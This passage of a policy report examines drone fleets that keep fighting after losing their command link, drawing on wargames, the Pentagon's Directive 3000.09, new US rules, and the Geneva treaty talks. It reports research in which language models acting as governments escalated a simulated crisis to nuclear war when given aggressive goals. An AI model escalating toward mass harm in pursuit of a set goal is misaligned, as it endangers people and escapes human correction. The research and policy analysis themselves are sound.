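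Events partly supported both sides. A ceasefire followed, and the governments signed a memorandum in June, so delegation hadn't made agreement impossible. But in July, Hilotin's *Chaos in Iran’s chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* still reported missile fire alongside diplomacy. Iran's leaders evidently still wanted central command. By August the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had made six military appointments in 48 hours, according to Sharifi's *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*. Iran International's *Mojtaba Khamenei orders integration of Iran’s top military command bodies* (2026) reports that he also ordered the top command bodies to integrate.

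The war also casts some doubt on Wu's claim that other targets can't substitute for leaders. Shuker and Milburn report that Iran's serviceable missile launchers fell from about 480 to roughly 100. That cut the number of missiles Iran could fire at once by nearly four-fifths, regardless of who had authority to fire them. The remaining fifth might still deter any attacker if the missiles carried nuclear warheads, but with conventional warheads the loss matters a great deal.

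Iran could regain control of its provincial commanders in several ways that would not work with a fleet of autonomous weapons. A commander can hear about a ceasefire on the radio, receive a messenger or decide that a strike on Oman would be foolish. Tehran can also replace a commander who keeps firing.

### RAND's 2020 wargame

In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues used a wargame to study how autonomous weapons might affect a crisis. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game was set in a future Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems, and the players could choose how much autonomy to give them.

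The players used those settings to send messages, and showed resolve by giving their machines more freedom. The machines' speed then led to escalation that nobody intended. The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much, but people died as the fighting escalated, and Wong says it was "a different game after that".

Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Both findings count against the fallback as a deterrent. An enemy may have less reason to expect a response to destroying an empty boat than to killing a ship's crew.

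Using autonomy to show resolve resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. Keating reports a similar thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which President Kennedy programs ships to fire on any vessel that crosses the Cuban blockade. But unlike the discarded steering wheel, a software setting is invisible to the enemy, who may suspect that someone can change it back.

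### Games since then

Keating played in a 2025 game run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution, in which congressional-style policy staff and China specialists took the part of Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. The players could switch on an AI system to coordinate their ships' defences. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. If that means it classifies 19 out of 20 contacts correctly, and its errors are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 contacts.

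Keating's group switched the system on but required a person to approve each shot. A few days later in the scenario, it still malfunctioned and killed Americans. Hoover's designers scripted that event, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems fail. Every group chose to keep a person in control, however dangerous the crisis became, and those choices are better evidence than the malfunction. People who refuse to delegate while they can still communicate might also refuse to authorise a fallback beforehand, although the game centred on a malfunction and didn't test a lost link.

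Hoover and CNAS ran another tabletop game on how to stop uncrewed vehicles colliding with Chinese ones. Breaking Defense reports that the experts who played it thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to. This is encouraging for a cut-off fleet, since rules that one side can follow alone need no communication with the other.

Some newer games use AI systems as players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two AI-run nuclear powers into a border crisis. The countries avoided war, even after the researchers gave one of them extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis led to nuclear war. In earlier games by Kenneth Payne, 95 per cent of simulations included tactical nuclear use.

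League and Dawson suspect that the goals built into a game cause much of the escalation, but they say they have too few runs to prove it. Their players were language models acting as governments, which is a very different task from choosing targets for a drone. The result is still relevant to the fallback, because a fleet that can't receive new orders has to pursue the goal its commanders gave it before launch. The same software could fight a very different war if that goal were to destroy the enemy's army rather than to hold a valley.

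### What a few games can show

A single game can show that a chain of events is possible, and can reveal a danger its designers hadn't considered. Wong quotes Schelling's remark that even intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a national security website, a game played only once or twice is also valuable for showing how and why players reach their decisions.

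A few games can't show how likely escalation is. If three independent games all end in war, the true rate could still be as low as about 30 per cent. To detect a rise in escalation from 20 to 40 per cent, researchers would need roughly 80 games with the weapons and 80 without, which would take up a lot of generals' time. *Algorithmic Stability* describes a step in this direction, a set of crisis games that CSIS ran in 2023 as a randomised trial with experienced players.

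AI players make it practical to run hundreds of games, but they also introduce errors. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events, apparently because the models were repeating history.

A game also cannot establish how well a weapon works, because the designers have to decide that before anyone plays. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. If such rules give a vehicle that has lost its command link a 90 per cent chance of identifying its target, players will learn how to use a vehicle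 with that accuracy, whether or not anyone can build one.

Researchers could test the deterrence claim directly by giving one team a fleet that stops when it loses contact and another team a fleet that fights on. They would tell each team's opponents which fleet they face, then count how often those opponents attack headquarters. They should also let some links fail by accident, and keep the game running after the first ceasefire offer to see whether the teams can still end the war.

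## What official rules say about weapons that lose contact

Governments have to decide which weapons to allow before anyone has run such experiments. Their rules show which risks armed forces accept, but not whether a weapon works. The most detailed public rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the source of the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons given at the start. The 2012 directive and its 2023 replacement treat lost links differently.

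### A sentence about lost communications

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's rules required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Under this rule, a drone could finish its attack on a chosen tank after jamming began, but it couldn't look for another tank.

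The sentence was part of a list of weapons that could skip a special review by senior officials. A drone that searched for new targets after losing contact needed that review, but the military could still develop and use the drone if three of those officials approved.

The 2023 version doesn't contain the sentence. Instead, the Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A fallback fleet has such a mode, so it still needs senior review.

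The change therefore makes little difference to a deliberately designed fallback, but it could matter for accidents. Suppose a drone loses its link while following a marked truck, loses sight of the truck behind trees and locks on to a different one. The 2012 sentence required its designers to prevent this. Under the 2023 version, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to choose a target, so only the general duty to minimise failures applies.

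The department doesn't appear to have explained the deletion in public. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, annotates the new version paragraph by paragraph in *NOTEWORTHY* but doesn't mention the missing sentence. Officials did explain why they had cut a phrase about "loss of control" to unauthorised parties. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the officials found the word "control" unclear and preferred to focus on human judgment.

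*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives jamming in Ukraine as one reason for updating the directive, because it showed how easily an enemy can disrupt remotely piloted weapons. The drafters may have removed the sentence for that reason, but Horowitz doesn't say so. They may instead have thought that the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon made the sentence redundant.

### Limits on time and area

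Under the 2023 directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version limited only time. Scharre concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

A fleet that has lost contact can't consult an operator, so it has to stop when it reaches its limit on time or area. This appears to rule out the most ambitious fallback, a fleet that fights on until contact returns, since nobody can know when that will be. However, the directive sets no maximum for either limit, so a fleet could still comply if its commander wanted it to hunt for 12 hours across a whole province.

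The limit on area is harder to obey under jamming. Suppose a fleet may attack only inside a square 20 kilometres on each side. Without satellite navigation, each drone estimates its position from its speed and heading, with an error of up to 2 per cent of the distance flown. To be sure of staying inside the square, it must keep at least the distance of that possible error from the edge.

| Distance flown | Possible error | Share of the square it can safely use |
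|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 2 km | 64% |
| 250 km | 5 km | 25% |
| 500 km | 10 km | none |

After 500 kilometres, the drone has to stop attacking even if it has time left, unless it can correct the error by matching camera images to stored maps.

### Human judgment without a link

The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Horowitz argues that judgment before launch is enough. In one example, a pilot fires a missile where communications don't work. The missile switches on its seeker, finds a target by computer vision and attacks it. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but Horowitz considers the requirement met because a commander authorised the use of force and the pilot fired the missile.

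By this reasoning, a fleet can lose its link and still comply. But the missile searches for only a short time after the pilot has judged the situation, whereas a commander who approves a six-hour hunt at 06:00 must predict what will be on the road at noon. The directive doesn't limit the time between approval and attack, except by requiring the fleet to stay within whatever time limit the commander sets.

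Horowitz expects autonomous attacks on ships and aircraft to be easier to justify than attacks on individual people, and thinks an autonomous tank would need a lot of human oversight. The accident record is consistent with this view, since mistakes make up a larger share of attacks when few of the objects present are hostile.

The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody can send a deactivation command to a fleet that has lost contact. The drones could deactivate themselves, but a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank may not detect its error. Still, the principle can hardly require a working link at all times, because Horowitz's missile would not meet that requirement either.

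### What testers would have to check

Weapons must work against enemies who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, so a proper test of a fallback fleet would have to include jamming. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is unprogrammed behaviour that arises when parts of a system interact with each other or their surroundings.

Testing a fleet is a much bigger job than testing a single drone. Suppose a drone has four modes: following orders, waiting for its link, choosing its own targets and returning home. One drone has 12 possible switches between modes. Ten drones can be in more than a million combinations of modes (4¹⁰), and weather and enemy action add further variation. Testers can fly only a tiny fraction of these, so they would depend heavily on simulation.

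How a weapon switches between modes also matters, as the Fire Scout helicopter showed when it abandoned its lost-link routine. Under the directive, the Pentagon's testing office can order a new test of the whole system if engineers later change how a weapon makes those switches. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

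Before a weapon enters service, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This can protect people from weapons launched later, but engineers cannot reprogram a fleet that is already out of contact.

### Senior review and its exceptions

A fallback fleet needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and another review before it enters service. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. A software update that added the fallback to an existing drone would need the same approval. In principle a fleet could pass, because the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

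The directive also sets no maximum error rate. Designers have to minimise failures by reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon able to complete its mission. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether officials would reject the 500-unit fleet described earlier, which would be expected to make 20 wrong attacks.

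The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version used "and" in its list of the three officials who could request a waiver. The 2023 version uses "or", which Scharre takes to mean that any one of them can ask. The department would be most likely to use the waiver during a war in which jamming was defeating its drones, when it would be most tempted by the fallback and have the least time to test it.

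Nobody outside the department knows how strict the reviewers are. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, and an official declined in 2023 to discuss individual weapons.

Some autonomous weapons do not need the review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast attacks or attacks by many weapons at once. These weapons may select objects such as missiles or drones as targets, but not people. Horowitz's example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980 and that a sailor can switch to automatic.

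The 2012 version limited this exemption to weapons located with the people they protected. Scharre points out that those people could physically shut down a faulty weapon. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and weapons that guard uncrewed vehicles. If the network fails, nobody may be close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

The table applies the 2023 rules to several designs.

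| Design | Needs senior review? | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that attack only targets an operator chose | No | They may finish those attacks |
| Fleet that hunts within a set area for two hours | Yes | It may continue, but must stop at either limit |
| Fleet that hunts until contact returns | Yes | It appears to break the time rule |
| Laser defending a base, with its crew beside it | No | The crew can still switch it off |
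| The same laser, supervised only by radio | No, if operators can really intervene | Nobody can intervene |
| Seabed mine | No, because the directive excludes mines | The directive sets no limit |

The exclusion of mines is an odd result, because a mine may stay out of contact for longer than any drone.

### "In the loop"

American officials have repeatedly described the directive as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes him as "simply wrong" on this point.

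The mistaken belief that Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop persisted after the directive's 2023 rewrite. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said in 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase doesn't appear in the directive, and Horowitz writes that his office left it out intentionally.

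Without changing the directive, the department could approve a drone that chooses targets when it has no link. A commander who believes the official's version will think such a drone is forbidden, and a lawmaker who believes it may see no need for new limits.

### The revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised version appears to have become public by early December.

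The memorandum doesn't mention lost links, but two of its requirements are hard to reconcile when a fleet is jammed. Military AI must be "controllable", meaning people can monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". They can do neither once a fleet is out of contact. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, which an enemy could do by jamming a fleet that stops when it loses contact.

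A fleet that loses contact therefore fails the first requirement if it keeps fighting and the second if it stops. Links that survive jamming, the main alternative to the fallback, would satisfy both, which counts in their favour. The drafters may not have been thinking of jamming, though. The second requirement mentions contract clauses, and Liang describes an earlier dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public may never see all the rules.

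### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of these requirements into law. According to Liang, the annual defence bill it approved on 10 June 2026 would require that autonomous weapons:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
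- keep records of how they selected targets.

The bill's wording, as Liang reports it, could mean that these features must work throughout a mission, which would outlaw the fallback. It could also mean only that weapons must be built with them, in which case a jammed fleet could comply even though nobody could use the features.

Another bill before the U.S. Congress would change the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without intervention by, or communication with, a human operator. The Pentagon's definition uses "select and engage". Because the bill uses "or", a drone that loses its signal 300 metres from a target its pilot has marked might count as an autonomous weapon, unless the bill exempts it.

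The committee's bill would also set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help fill a large gap in the evidence, but analysts would also need records of uneventful uses to calculate an error rate.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version that leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought the Senate provisions faced an "uncertain path" through Congress.

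### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is preparing to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial version of the command working by 1 October.

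A new command needs authority from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The Senate committee had already proposed something similar. Liang describes its bill as requiring a robotics command, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* describes it as allowing the Pentagon to create one.

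A single headquarters could require drones from different manufacturers to behave the same way when they lose contact, which would make a mixed fleet more predictable. It could also spread one faulty design across all the services. The mission statement Vincent quotes emphasises building cheap drones quickly and in large numbers, and doesn't mention lost links.

### The Geneva talks and other governments

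Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. The UN set 2026 as the target for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reported in July 2026 that governments hadn't achieved the main aims of the talks, partly because they disagreed about how to define such weapons. The expert group works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

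The group has agreed on some principles that would apply to a fleet that has lost contact. Its 2023 report recommended that, where necessary, countries limit the types of target a weapon can engage and where, for how long and at what scale it operates. A fallback with a timer and a boundary could meet these limits without a command link.

In September 2025, 42 countries called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A fleet that has lost contact could meet this standard only if setting limits before launch counts as control. The United States has consistently opposed the phrase. Horowitz argues that the phrase implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't have.

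The United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, and says it aims for meaningful human control through human involvement suited to the context. Under British policy, people can sometimes exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance instead of supervising it in real time. The policy could therefore permit a fallback that operates within those limits after losing contact, but not one that chooses its own.

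China's position deals most directly with whether anyone can switch a weapon off. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics, one of which is that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. A fleet with no link and no timer would seem to have that characteristic. But the others include indiscriminate killing and the ability to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing an army is likely to build, and adding a simple timer might be enough to exempt a weapon.

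Russia opposes a new treaty and argues that existing law is sufficient. It has suggested that people can keep control of a weapon by limiting its targets, area and operating time, and by being able to deactivate it. But it wants each country to choose its own methods. If the Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia really had no antennas, nobody could have deactivated them by radio after launch.
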